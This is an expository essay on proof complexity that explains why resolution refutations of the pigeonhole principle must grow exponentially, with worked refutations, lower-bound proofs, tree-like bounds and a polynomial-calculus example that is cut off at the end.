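# Why a contradiction among many beliefs can be hard to derive: proof length and the pigeonhole principle

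## What are the inconsistent beliefs, and how is the length of a refutation measured?

Proof complexity, a branch of logic and theoretical computer science, studies how long proofs have to be. Researchers choose rules of inference and a set of statements that cannot all be true, then try to find the length of the shortest derivation of a contradiction under those rules. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. Beyersdorff (2026), in *Introduction to Proof Complexity*, traces the principle to the mathematician Dirichlet, who stated it in 1834 for objects in boxes.

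We can tell that 11 pigeons will not fit singly into 10 holes by counting the pigeons and the holes. Suppose a reasoner cannot count, and instead has a long list of particular beliefs, such as "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2 or ... or hole 10" and "pigeons 1 and 2 are not both in hole 1". It also has one simple rule for combining two beliefs into a third. The beliefs still contradict one another, and the rule is strong enough to derive the contradiction, but doing so can take a very large number of steps. For the rule known as resolution, Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of holes, so with enough holes no reasoner could write the derivation down.

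In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, a rule called explosion. A reasoner who believed everything that followed from its beliefs, an idealisation called logical omniscience, would therefore believe every sentence if its beliefs contained even one hidden contradiction. People often hold inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. One possible explanation is that the contradiction takes too many steps for them to derive. Whether the theorems of proof complexity support that explanation depends on what counts as a belief, a rule and a step.

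### Clauses and consistency

A variable stands for a simple statement that is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a belief set is a finite list of clauses, all of which the reasoner accepts. An assignment makes each variable true or false. It satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true, and it satisfies the belief set if it satisfies every clause. The belief set is consistent (computer scientists usually say "satisfiable") if some assignment satisfies it, and inconsistent if none does.

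Razborov (2023) remarks in *Propositional proof complexity* that clauses can encode virtually all the statements that researchers in the field study, so limiting a reasoner's beliefs to clauses is a milder restriction than it sounds. The empty clause has no literals for an assignment to make true, so it is always false. It is the contradiction that a refutation derives.

To show that a belief set is consistent, it is enough to give one assignment that makes every belief true, which others can then check. Showing that it is inconsistent means showing that every assignment fails, and N variables have 2^N assignments. The beliefs about 11 pigeons and 10 holes involve 110 variables, which gives about 1.3 × 10³³ assignments. That is too many to check one at a time, so a reasoner needs another way to prove that none of them works.

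### The pigeonhole beliefs

The variable x(i, j) stands for the statement that pigeon i is in hole j. With n + 1 pigeons and n holes, there are n(n + 1) variables. The belief set has two kinds of clause.

- For each pigeon i, a pigeon clause: x(i, 1) or x(i, 2) or … or x(i, n). The pigeon is in some hole.
- For each hole j and each pair of different pigeons i and k, a hole clause: not x(i, j) or not x(k, j). The two pigeons are not both in that hole.

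There are n + 1 pigeon clauses. The pigeons form n(n + 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs a separate clause for each of the n holes, so the total is n + 1 + n²(n + 1)/2 clauses. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) gives the same total.

| Holes | Pigeons | Variables | Pigeon clauses | Hole clauses | All clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | 110 | 11 | 550 | 561 |
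| 100 | 101 | 10,100 | 101 | 505,000 | 505,101 |

The reasoner's beliefs are about particular pigeons and holes, such as pigeon 7 and hole 4, and no clause on the list states how many pigeons there are. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) attributes the difficulty to the fact that the problem is "all about" counting, which is awkward to do with clauses. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) write in *Lecture 20* that resolution "has no clue how to count".

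This way of writing the beliefs is a convention that goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Cook. In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) point out that adding auxiliary variables reduces the number of clauses needed to express "at most one pigeon per hole" from the order of n³ to the order of n². The classical theorems concern the list without these variables.

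Three well-known variants of this list keep all its clauses and add more. The weak pigeonhole principle has m pigeons, where m may be far larger than n + 1. The functional version forbids a pigeon from sitting in two holes at once, which the plain list allows. The onto version requires every hole to hold some pigeon. Any refutation of the plain list also refutes each variant, so none is harder to refute than the original. They can be easier, so a lower bound proved for the plain list may not hold for them.

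### The resolution rule

Resolution has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x", where A and B are whatever other literals the two clauses contain. For example, "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or pigeon 1 is in hole 2" and "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1" give "pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". This step resolves on "pigeon 1 is in hole 1", which appears in the first clause and is negated in the second.

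The rule is sound: it never derives a falsehood from truths. Suppose both premises are true. If x is false, A must be true, because otherwise the first premise would be false. If x is true, B must be true, because otherwise the second premise would be false. In both cases, "A or B" is true.

A refutation is a sequence of clauses ending in the empty clause, in which every line is either one of the original beliefs or the result of resolving two earlier lines. Its length is the number of lines. *How to discover short, shorter, and the shortest proofs of unsatisfiability* (Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual practice of counting the original beliefs as lines when the refutation uses them. For two pigeons and one hole, the beliefs are "pigeon 1 is in the hole", "pigeon 2 is in the hole" and "not both". Two resolution steps derive the empty clause from these three beliefs,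 so the length is five.

Resolution is also complete for refutations, meaning that every inconsistent belief set has one. The proof gives a first, very poor estimate of the refutation's length. We put the variables in some order and draw the tree of all the ways of setting them true or false. If the beliefs are inconsistent, every full path through the tree makes some belief false, and we write that belief at the end of the path. We then work back towards the root, writing a clause at each fork. At a fork on the variable x, each branch leads to a clause that is false given the choices up to and including x. If one of these clauses contains neither x nor "not x", we copy it to the fork. Otherwise one clause contains x and the other contains "not x", and resolving them gives a clause that is already false before x is set. The clause at the root is false before any variable is set, so it must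 be the empty clause.

This procedure needs at most one step per fork. With six variables, the case of 3 pigeons and 2 holes, that is at most 63 steps. With 110 variables, the limit is about the number of assignments, so the guarantee that a refutation exists doesn't ensure that it is short enough to write out.

Resolution is complete only for refutations. Beyersdorff gives the example that "p or q" follows from "p", but resolution cannot derive it because there is nothing to resolve. Many presentations therefore add a second rule, weakening, which derives "C or D" from any clause C. Razborov calls weakening cosmetic because leaving it out does not change the complexity of refutations. But it makes explosion easy to see, since one application of weakening to the empty clause gives any clause D.

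Explosion also holds without any derivation. A conclusion follows from some beliefs if every assignment that satisfies the beliefs also satisfies the conclusion. No assignment satisfies the pigeonhole beliefs, so every conclusion trivially follows from them, whether or not anyone derives it. But a reasoner who has to write down each line can reach an arbitrary conclusion by writing out a whole refutation of its own beliefs and then adding one more line.

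### Three pigeons and two holes

The pigeons are 1, 2 and 3, the holes are A and B, and "1A" means "pigeon 1 is in hole A". The nine beliefs and a complete refutation are below.

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1A or 1B | belief |
| 2 | 2A or 2B | belief |
| 3 | 3A or 3B | belief |
| 4 | not 1A or not 2A | belief |
| 5 | not 1A or not 3A | belief |
| 6 | not 2A or not 3A | belief |
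| 7 | not 1B or not 2B | belief |
| 8 | not 1B or not 3B | belief |
| 9 | not 2B or not 3B | belief |
| 10 | 1A or not 2B | lines 1 and 7, resolving on 1B |
| 11 | 1A or 2A | lines 2 and 10, resolving on 2B |
| 12 | 1B or not 2A | lines 1 and 4, resolving on 1A |
| 13 | 1B or 2B | lines 2 and 12, resolving on 2A |
| 14 | 2A or not 3A | lines 5 and 11, resolving on 1A |
| 15 | not 3A | lines 6 and 14, resolving on 2A |
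| 16 | 2B or not 3B | lines 8 and 13, resolving on 1B |
| 17 | not 3B | lines 9 and 16, resolving on 2B |
| 18 | 3B | lines 3 and 15, resolving on 3A |
| 19 | the empty clause | lines 17 and 18, resolving on 3B |

This is the argument a person might give. Lines 11 and 13 establish that pigeons 1 and 2 occupy both holes, so pigeon 3 cannot be in A (line 15) or B (line 17), but it must be in one of them. In *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of UNSAT formulas*, Sidorov, Van der Linden and colleagues (2026) proved by computer search that no refutation of these nine beliefs has fewer than 19 lines.

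The example is slightly misleading because it is so small. Each of the nine beliefs has two literals, and resolving two such clauses never produces a longer one. With six variables there are only 73 possible clauses of at most two literals, including the empty clause, so a resolution refutation that never repeats a line cannot be long. With three holes, each pigeon clause has three literals, and resolving two clauses can produce a longer one.

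The plan behind the refutation generalises. The first k pigeons cannot all fit into k − 1 holes, so whichever k − 1 holes one sets aside, at least one of those pigeons must be in one of the remaining holes. Each such claim is a clause, and resolution can derive the claims about k pigeons from the claims about k − 1 pigeons. In the table, lines 11 and 13 are the claims for k = 2, with hole B and then hole A set aside. When k reaches n + 1, no holes remain, and the claim is the empty clause.

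This plan takes many steps because the reasoner cannot express "any k − 1 holes" and needs a separate clause for each particular choice, of which there are 2ⁿ in all. The total is n(n + 3) × 2ⁿ⁻² resolution steps, which is 10 for two holes, 33,280 for ten and about 3.3 × 10³³ for a hundred. A computer can therefore easily follow it for the 11 pigeons of the opening puzzle, though a person would find it tedious, and neither could finish it for 101 pigeons. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) gives the same kind of upper bound in general form, stating that some refutation has length at most exponential in a constant multiple of n.

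### No single belief is to blame

None of the 561 beliefs about 11 pigeons can be singled out as the bad one, because the set is minimally inconsistent. *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (2026) defines this in the standard way, as meaning that the whole set is inconsistent but removing any one clause leaves a consistent set.

We can check this by removing each kind of clause in turn. If the reasoner gives up the pigeon clause for pigeon i, then pigeon i can stay outside while the other n pigeons go into the n holes, one each, and every remaining belief is true. Pitassi and Orshansky (2025), in *Resolution Lower Bounds Via The Pigeonhole Principle*, call such an arrangement a critical assignment and count n! of them for each pigeon, or (n + 1)! in total. With ten holes, there are 39,916,800 such arrangements, and each makes exactly one of the 561 beliefs false.

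If the reasoner instead gives up the hole clause for pigeons i and k and hole j, both pigeons can go in hole j. The other n − 1 pigeons can then each have one of the other n − 1 holes to themselves, and every remaining belief is again true. With 3 pigeons and 2 holes, dropping line 1 allows pigeon 2 in A and pigeon 3 in B, with pigeon 1 in neither hole. Dropping line 4 allows pigeons 1 and 2 in A and pigeon 3 in B. The other seven cases differ only in which pigeons and holes are involved.

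So any 560 of the 561 beliefs are consistent, as are all the beliefs that concern only ten of the pigeons. A reasoner who checks only some of the beliefs at a time will find no contradiction. Even after it learns that the full set is inconsistent, it can't use logic alone to choose which belief to drop, because dropping any one of them would restore consistency.

Minimal inconsistency also gives a crude lower limit on length. Every belief has to appear in the refutation, because a refutation that left one out would refute a consistent set. Each resolution step joins only two lines, so combining c beliefs into a single conclusion takes at least c − 1 steps. Counting the beliefs themselves, the refutation has at least 2c − 1 lines. Sidorov and colleagues take this bound from earlier work by Tomáš Peitl and Stefan Szeider. The bound is 1,121 lines for ten holes and 1,010,201 for a hundred. A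 computer can easily handle that many lines, so any serious obstacle must come from something other than the number of beliefs.

### How fast is fast growth?

Sidorov and colleagues ran their search program on the pigeonhole beliefs for one to six holes. Their results can be compared with the minimum implied by the number of beliefs and with the length of the plan that works through every choice of holes.

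| Holes | Beliefs | Minimum from counting beliefs | Shortest found by the program | Length of the hole-by-hole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 22 | 43 | 69 | 58 |
| 4 | 45 | 89 | 278 | 157 |
| 5 | 81 | 161 | 1,368 | 401 |
| 6 | 133 | 265 | 10,005 | 997 |

The program established that its refutations for one and two holes were the shortest possible. For three or more holes, it reported only the shortest it had found, and the systematic plan produces shorter ones, a tenth as long at six holes. The lengths for three or more holes are upper limits, so they are not evidence that short refutations don't exist. Six data points would be weak evidence about growth anyway, because many slow-growing formulas fit them closely.

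It matters whether the length of a refutation grows polynomially or exponentially with n. A length grows polynomially if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. It grows exponentially if, on average, it multiplies by at least some fixed factor greater than one each time n increases by one. For example, 2ⁿ doubles each time.

| n | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
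| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A machine that writes a billion lines a second needs a thousandth of a second to write a million lines, about 13 days for 2⁵⁰ lines, and about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰. A machine a thousand times faster raises the largest feasible n by about ten if the refutation has 2ⁿ lines, and multiplies it by ten if the refutation has n³ lines.

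An exponential function can still be small at a given n, however. For example, 2 to the power n/20 equals only 32 at n = 100, and it does not overtake n³ until n is about 550. A reasoner with a hundred beliefs, or even a hundred thousand, can therefore conclude rather little from a theorem that refutations grow exponentially until someone supplies the constants.

### Proof systems, length and size

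All the refutations so far, and their lengths, have been in resolution. Resolution is one example of a proof system, a notion that Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined in 1979. A proof system for inconsistency is a set of rules under which only inconsistent belief sets have refutations, every inconsistent belief set has one, and a computer can check any proposed refutation in time polynomial in its length. Without the third condition, merely stating that the beliefs are inconsistent would count as a one-line refutation.

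The definition of a proof system is very broad. Writing out all the assignments and marking a false belief beside each one is a proof system, as Beyersdorff notes of truth tables, because checking the table takes little longer than reading it. The ordinary textbook rules of propositional logic form another. The length of the shortest refutation can differ enormously between systems, so a claim that a contradiction takes many steps to reach must specify the system. Someone who finds the contradiction by counting to 11 and to 10 is using different rules from resolution, so their quick argument is not a short resolution refutation.

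The length of a refutation is the number of lines in it. Some papers instead measure its size, which is the number of symbols. The choice hardly matters for resolution, because a line cannot contain more literals than there are variables. The size is therefore at most the length times a small polynomial in n, and if one grows exponentially in n, so does the other. In systems that allow arbitrary formulas as lines, a single line can be very long, so a proof with few lines can still have many symbols.

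### Three things "hard" can mean

People call a contradiction hard to derive in at least three different situations.

A set of inconsistent beliefs may have no short refutation in the proof system the reasoner uses. Whether one exists depends only on the beliefs and the proof system, not on how clever the reasoner is or how long it has had to think. The pigeonhole beliefs have no short refutation in resolution. People know that these beliefs are inconsistent and how a refutation would go, but writing it out in full is infeasible.

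A short refutation may also exist without any efficient method for finding it. Razborov reports that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm finds small resolution refutations in every case where they exist. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. This difficulty applies to methods that must handle many belief sets. For any single belief set with a short refutation, a trivial program can print that refutation, though we may not know which program does so.

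The remaining possibility is that a short refutation exists but nobody has looked for it, or nobody has looked in the right place. Sidorov and colleagues describe a planning problem for several robots. A standard solver's refutation took more than four million resolution steps, even after redundant lines were removed, but they found one with fewer than 25,000. The solver missed the shorter refutation because its designers put reaching a verdict quickly ahead of keeping the refutation short. The difference is smaller for the six-hole pigeonhole problem, where the search program's refutation has 10,005 lines and the one from the plan has 997.

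A reasoner that has searched for a year without finding a contradiction cannot tell from that failure alone whether its rules permit no short refutation, whether a short one exists that its method will never find, or whether it would find one by searching a little longer. It cannot even tell whether its beliefs are inconsistent. Showing that no short refutation exists requires a proof that covers every possible refutation, including those nobody has thought of.

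## Why does every resolution refutation of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially?

The hole-by-hole plan takes too many steps for a hundred holes. A cleverer plan might need far fewer, but Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps must still grow at least exponentially with the number of holes. For some fixed number c greater than 1 and every large enough n, every resolution refutation of the beliefs about n + 1 pigeons and n holes has at least cⁿ lines.

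Cook and Pitassi (1990) summarise Haken's method in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*. Haken considered all the ways of seating n/4 of the pigeons in separate holes, and linked each seating to a complicated clause in the refutation that the seating does not make true. Nearly all seatings make any given complicated clause true, so each such clause is linked to only a tiny fraction of the seatings. The refutation must therefore contain a great many complicated clauses. Cook and Pitassi report that Haken's argument gives c = 1.49^0.01, or about 1.004, for n above 200.

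According to *More Pigeons, and a Proof Complexity Lower Bound*, Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi found a simpler proof in 1996, building on work by Buss. The version below follows Worrell's lecture notes, *Lower Bounds for Resolution* (2024), which work out the arithmetic in full. Every refutation must contain a very wide clause, meaning one with many variables. A short refutation has few wide clauses, and assigning some of the pigeons to well-chosen holes removes them all. This leaves a refutation without wide clauses for a smaller pigeonhole problem, which is impossible.

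### Seating every pigeon but one

There are p = n + 1 pigeons. The proof uses only the critical assignments from the previous section, which place n of the pigeons in the n holes, one each, and so make only the unplaced pigeon's clause false. We can ignore all other assignments because the resolution rule is sound on each assignment separately.

On a critical assignment every hole holds exactly one pigeon, so "Pigeon 3 is not in hole A" is true exactly when some other pigeon is in hole A. We can therefore replace each negated variable in a clause with an "or" of positive ones, without changing the clause's truth value on any critical assignment. With three pigeons and two holes, "not 3A" becomes "1A or 2A", and "1A or not 2B" becomes "1A or 1B or 3B". The hole clause "not 1A or not 2A" becomes "1A or 2A or 3A", which is true on every critical assignment.

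After this translation, a line may no longer follow from earlier lines by the resolution rule. But any critical assignment that satisfies the two premises still satisfies the conclusion, which is enough for the proof. In *Resolution and the Weak Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss and Pitassi built a proof system from these positive clauses, with a rule that deals with one hole at a time. They showed that translating a refutation into this system never increases the number of steps.

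### Every refutation contains a wide clause

The weight of a clause measures how many pigeons it depends on. It is the size of the smallest set of pigeons W such that the clause is true on every critical assignment that gives all the pigeons in W a hole. A pigeon clause has weight 1, because it is true whenever that one pigeon has a hole. A translated hole clause has weight 0. The empty clause has weight p, because it is always false and the full set of pigeons is the only set that no critical assignment can house.

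If a line follows from two earlier lines, its weight is at most the sum of theirs, because the sets of pigeons for those lines can be combined. Every refutation starts with weights of 0 and 1 and has to reach p, so it has a first line with a weight of at least p/3. Both of that line's premises have weights below p/3, so its own weight is below 2p/3.

To see that this line is wide, let C be the clause, W its smallest set, and w the number of pigeons in W. Pick any pigeon i in W. Since W is as small as possible, some critical assignment gives a hole to every pigeon in W except i and makes C false. Any pigeon k outside W has some hole j in this assignment. Replace k with i in hole j. Every pigeon in W now has a hole, so C must be true.

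The only changes are that "i is in j" has become true and "k is in j" has become false. Since C contains no negations, it can have gone from false to true only if it contains "i is in j". The p − w choices of k are all in different holes, so C contains at least p − w variables about pigeon i. The same holds for each of the w pigeons in W, so C contains at least w(p − w) variables in total. For w between p/3 and 2p/3, this is at least 2p²/9.

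With 11 pigeons, every translated refutation contains a clause with at least 28 of the 110 variables. With 101 pigeons, it contains one with at least 2,278 of the 10,100 variables. The lower bound of w(p − w) variables for a clause of weight w cannot be improved, because the hole-by-hole plan reaches it. A typical line in that plan is a clause meaning that at least one of k particular pigeons is outside k − 1 particular holes, and it has weight k and exactly k(p − k) variables.

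### Fixing pigeons one at a time

The second half of the proof shows that there must be many wide clauses, since one alone does not make a refutation long. Call a clause wide if it has at least p²/8 variables, and suppose that a translated refutation has L wide clauses. There are p(p − 1) variables in total, which is less than p², so each wide clause contains more than an eighth of them. By averaging, some variable must therefore appear in more than L/8 of the wide clauses.

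Suppose the variable is "pigeon i is in hole j". We set it to true and delete every clause that contains it, since those clauses are now true. From the remaining clauses, we delete the variables that put pigeon i in another hole or another pigeon in hole j, since these are now false. The result is a translated refutation for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, in which at most seven-eighths of the wide clauses remain.

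We repeat this p/4 times, keeping the cut-off at p²/8. Each round leaves fewer variables, so a clause above the cut-off contains a larger share of those left, and each round still removes at least an eighth of the remaining wide clauses. A refutation that starts with 1,000 wide clauses would have none left after 52 rounds.

After p/4 rounds, 3p/4 pigeons and at most (7/8)^(p/4) × L wide clauses remain. The remaining lines still refute a pigeonhole problem, so they must include a clause with at least 2/9 × (3p/4)² = p²/8 variables, which makes it wide. Since at least one wide clause remains, (7/8)^(p/4) × L must be at least 1, so L must be at least (8/7)^(p/4), which is slightly more than 2^(p/21).

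Every resolution refutation for n + 1 pigeons and n holes therefore has at least 2^((n+1)/21) lines. The bound also holds for the functional and onto versions of the beliefs, because critical assignments satisfy the extra clauses. The argument does not extend to cases with far more pigeons than holes, because a clause of this width then contains too small a share of the variables. Raz and Razborov later had to find other methods for those cases.

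### The bound is weak for small n

The table compares this bound with Haken's original one. It also gives the minimum that follows from having to use every belief and the length of the hole-by-hole plan.

| Holes | Haken's constant, 1.49^(n/100) | Simplified proof, 2^((n+1)/21) | Minimum from counting beliefs | Hole-by-hole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | does not apply | about 28 | 1,010,201 | 3.3 × 10³³ |
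| 1,000 | about 54 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10³⁰⁶ |
| 10,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴³ | 1.0 × 10¹² | 5.0 × 10³⁰¹⁷ |

For 100 holes, the exponential bound is useless because it requires only about 28 lines, while counting the beliefs a refutation must use gives a minimum of more than half a million. The exponential bound becomes the larger of the two only at about 580 holes. Even at 1,000 holes, it allows a refutation that a machine writing a billion lines a second could finish in under three days. At 10,000 holes, no machine could write out the number of lines the bound requires.

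No known refutation is anywhere near that short, and the minimum for 100 holes may well be astronomical, but this theorem does not prove that it is. Changing the cut-off for "wide" hardly helps. Pitassi and Orshansky use n(n + 1)/10 and state a bound of 2^(n/20), which is 32 for 100 holes.

The bound also looks weaker when we measure it against the number of beliefs. The list for n holes has about n³/2 clauses, so a million beliefs correspond to only about 126 holes. As Nordström and de Rezende point out, the bound is exponential in the cube root of the size of the list. Some other inconsistent belief sets need refutations exponential in their full size.

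### The shortest known refutation

The hole-by-hole plan is still the best known, up to polynomial factors. *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles* (Dantchev, 2002) bounds its size by a constant times n² × 2ⁿ. Buss and Pitassi worked through sets of pigeons instead of sets of holes and obtained n³ × 2ⁿ. The minimum size is somewhere between 2^(n/21) and roughly 2ⁿ, so the lower bound supports Dantchev's description of the hole-by-hole size as optimal only up to the constant in the exponent.

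Dantchev also describes a refutation with much narrower clauses. A typical clause rules out one particular placement of pigeons, such as "pigeon 1 is not in hole 3, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 7, or pigeon 3 is not in hole 4". No clause in this refutation has more than n literals before translation, and the original pigeon clauses already have that many. The lower-bound proof therefore has to translate the clauses, replacing each negated variable with n positive ones, before measuring their width.

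The narrow clauses make the refutation much longer, about 2.7 × n × n! steps. For ten holes, that is about 99 million steps, compared with 33,280 for the hole-by-hole plan. The narrow refutation treats pigeons 1 and 2 in holes A and B, respectively, as a separate case from the same pigeons in B and A. The hole-by-hole plan covers both cases in one line, because that line depends on which holes we set aside, not on which pigeon is in which hole.

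### Refutations that cannot reuse a line

An ordinary refutation can use a derived line any number of times. In a tree-like refutation, each derived line can be a premise only once, so a reasoner who needs it again has to derive it again. This restriction doesn't affect the previous section's refutation for three pigeons and two holes, which never uses a derived line twice. With three or more holes, the hole-by-hole plan does reuse derived lines.

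A tree-like refutation, read backwards from the empty clause, amounts to a tree of questions. Each question is whether a particular pigeon is in a particular hole, and each branch follows the answers until they contradict one of the original beliefs. Pitassi and Orshansky describe the obvious strategy of finding pigeon 1's hole, then pigeon 2's, and so on, which produces a tree with on the order of nⁿ nodes.

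They also prove that every such tree has at least 2ⁿ nodes. Suppose the first question is whether pigeon i is in hole j. If the answer is yes, the rest of that branch must refute the claim that the other n pigeons fit in the other n − 1 holes. If the answer is no, pigeon i might still be in some other hole k, so that branch must also refute the claim for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. Each extra hole therefore at least doubles the size of the tree. Buss and Pitassi proved the same bound for any number of pigeons greater than n.

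Dantchev closed most of the gap between 2ⁿ and nⁿ by proving that for even n a tree-like refutation has size at least (n/2 − 1)!. This bound grows like 2 to the power of a constant times n log n, which is faster than any fixed number to the power n. Unlike the general lower bound, it is already enormous at 100 holes, where it is about 6 × 10⁶², more than 10²⁹ times the length of the hole-by-hole plan. A reasoner who cannot keep intermediate conclusions therefore provably needs a much longer refutation.

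### What a clause cannot express

A person refutes the pigeonhole beliefs by noting that k pigeons take up k holes. A clause can list holes where particular pigeons might be, but it cannot express how many holes are full, so the hole-by-hole plan has to handle every set of k − 1 holes separately. With 100 holes and k = 50, there are about 10²⁹ such sets.

Pitassi and Orshansky give an informal reason to expect exponential growth in other refutations too. In the positive version of resolution, each step can remove only one hole's variables from a clause, and doing so adds at least one more pigeon. Clauses that mention more pigeons need more combinations of earlier clauses to remove the next hole. The k-th stage should therefore need about "n choose k" clauses, which again makes the total exponential. A refutation need not proceed in such orderly stages, so the proof by wide clauses is still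 needed.

Nordström and de Rezende present another proof, due to Pavel Pudlák, in which the difficulty comes from memory. A Defendant claims that all the pigeons fit. A forgetful Prosecutor asks questions such as "is pigeon 7 in hole 4?", writes down the answers, and may cross some out later. The Prosecutor follows an instruction book with a page for every possible record of answers. Any resolution refutation can be turned into a successful book with at most two pages for each line, so if every successful book is long, every refutation is long.

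The Defendant secretly places n/4 random pigeons in n/4 random holes and answers consistently with that placement. For any other pigeon, the Defendant says "no" until the record excludes half the holes, then secretly chooses a free hole for it. Simply saying "no" for as long as possible would fail, because the Prosecutor could ask about pigeons 1 and 2 until both had only the last hole left.

Against this strategy, the Prosecutor cannot win until the record gives, for each of at least n/4 pigeons, either its hole or at least n/2 holes where it is not. The probability that any one such record agrees with the secret seating shrinks exponentially with n. But for every possible seating, the book must have a page that agrees with it, so it needs exponentially many pages. A Prosecutor who could write "49 holes are taken" would not need to distinguish all these seatings, and *Further simulations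 between tropical and linear programming* (2026) confirms that a version of resolution whose lines can count has polynomial-size refutations of the pigeonhole principle, unless the counting is tightly limited.

### Finding the mistake in a refutation that is too short

Suppose someone presents 2⁴⁰⁰ lines as a refutation for 10,000 holes. The theorem requires more than 2⁴⁷⁶ lines, so at least one line does not follow from the lines it cites. Checking every line would find the mistake, but it would mean reading the whole refutation. In *Finding Bugs in Short Proofs*, presented at the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), Li, Li and Ren call finding such a line the refuter problem. They ask how hard it is for someone who can look up any line but has time for only polynomially many look-ups in n.

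The refuter problem is complete for rwPHP(PLS), a class of search problems that combines two kinds of search. This means that the refuter problem can be converted into any of the hardest problems in the class, and any of those can be converted into it.

PLS stands for polynomial local search. The task is to follow arrows through a network without loops until one reaches a dead end. A dead end always exists and is easy to recognise, but the path to it can be exponentially long. The other ingredient, rwPHP, is also a pigeonhole principle. Any method that compresses 2N objects into N codes and then tries to recover each object from its code must fail to recover at least half of them, and the task is to find one of these failures. Random guessing soon succeeds if the codes are easy to compute, but in rwPHP(PLS), computing a code requires a local search.

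*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds*, the full version of the same work, explains how the simplified proof of Haken's theorem leads to this kind of search. The objects are ways of seating some of the pigeons. We choose a seating, use it to simplify the supposed refutation, and cut down any clause that is still too wide. The result has no wide clauses, so it cannot be a valid refutation, and a local search finds a faulty step in it.

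That step may already have been faulty in the original refutation, in which case the search is over. Otherwise, the fault comes from cutting down a clause that the seating failed to remove. For any given wide clause, only a small fraction of seatings fail to remove it, so the clause's position and a short description form a short code that identifies the seating. If decoding does not return the same seating, the faulty step must be a mistake in the original refutation.

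The result in the other direction is more surprising, and it isn't specific to the pigeonhole beliefs. For any inconsistent belief set with a large enough lower bound on its resolution refutations, finding the mistake in a supposed refutation below that bound is at least as hard as every problem in rwPHP(PLS). Li and colleagues translate this into a statement about theories of arithmetic with restricted reasoning. They identify one strong enough to prove Haken's theorem, and show that its principles are necessary to prove any resolution lower bound of this kind. A reasoner confined to a weaker theory could not rule out that every inconsistent belief set has a short resolution refutation.

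In 1990, Cook and Pitassi gave an algorithm that finds a mistake in time polynomial in the length of the supposed refutation. It assigns pigeons to holes one at a time, each time choosing the hole that makes the most remaining complicated clauses true. Checking the refutation line by line also takes time polynomial in its length, so the main advance was the proof that the algorithm works. That proof uses only concepts computable in polynomial time, whereas Haken's counted exponentially large sets.

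Li and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem of Michal Garlík that statements of lower bounds on the length of resolution refutations, written as clauses in a standard way, are themselves hard for resolution. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stronger system, whose lines may alternate "and" and "or" a fixed number of times, can prove a broad class of resolution lower bounds. These proofs have quasipolynomial size, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Earlier proofs by Li and colleagues in such systems covered only exponentially large bounds, while the new ones also cover polynomial bounds.

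## What did Razborov's lower bounds add?

Haken's theorem applies to one proof system, resolution, when there is one more pigeon than holes. As *Lower Bounds on Hilbert's Nullstellensatz* recounts, Miklós Ajtai then proved a lower bound for bounded-depth Frege systems, whose lines may alternate "and" and "or" a fixed number of times. Later, in 1998, Alexander Razborov proved a bound for polynomial calculus, which uses equations instead of clauses. Between 2001 and 2004 he proved bounds for resolution that hold however many pigeons there are, improving on a breakthrough by Ran Raz.

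### Refuting beliefs with equations

In polynomial calculus, a true statement has the value 1, a false one has the value 0, and every line is a polynomial equation. Razborov gives the example of "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which becomes (1 − x₁) × x₂ × (1 − x₃) = 0. The left side is zero exactly when at least one of the three literals is true. The two rules allow a reasoner to add multiples of two earlier equations or to multiply an earlier equation by a variable. The reasoner can also use x² = x for every variable, since 0 and 1 are the only values allowed. A refutation is a derivation that ends in 1 = 0.

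The coefficients come from a field, a number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The field could be the rational numbers, or just 0 and 1 with 1 + 1 = 0.

A pigeon clause for n holes would become an unwieldy product of n factors, so researchers usually write x(i, 1) + … + x(i, n) = 1 instead and add equations that rule out pigeon i sitting in two holes. The hole clauses become x(i, j) × x(k, j) = 0.

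Take three pigeons and two holes, and let a₁ stand for "pigeon 1 is in hole A" and b₁ for "pigeon 1 is in hole B".

1. Pigeons 1 and 2 are not both in B, so b₁b₂ = 0. Replacing b₁ with 1 − a₁ and b₂ with 1 − a₂ gives 1 − a₁ − a₂ + a₁a₂ = 0.
2. They are not both in A, so a₁a₂ = 0, which leaves a₁ + a₂ = 1.
3. The same steps for the other two pairs give a₁ + a₃ = 1 and a₂ + a₃ = 1.
4. Subtracting a₁ + a₃ = 1 from a₁ + a₂ = 1 gives a₂ = a₃.
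5. Multiplying by a₂ gives a₂² = a₂a₃. The left side equals a₂ and the right side is 0, so a₂ = 0, and therefore a₃ = 0.
6. But a₂ + a₃ = 1, so 0 = 1.

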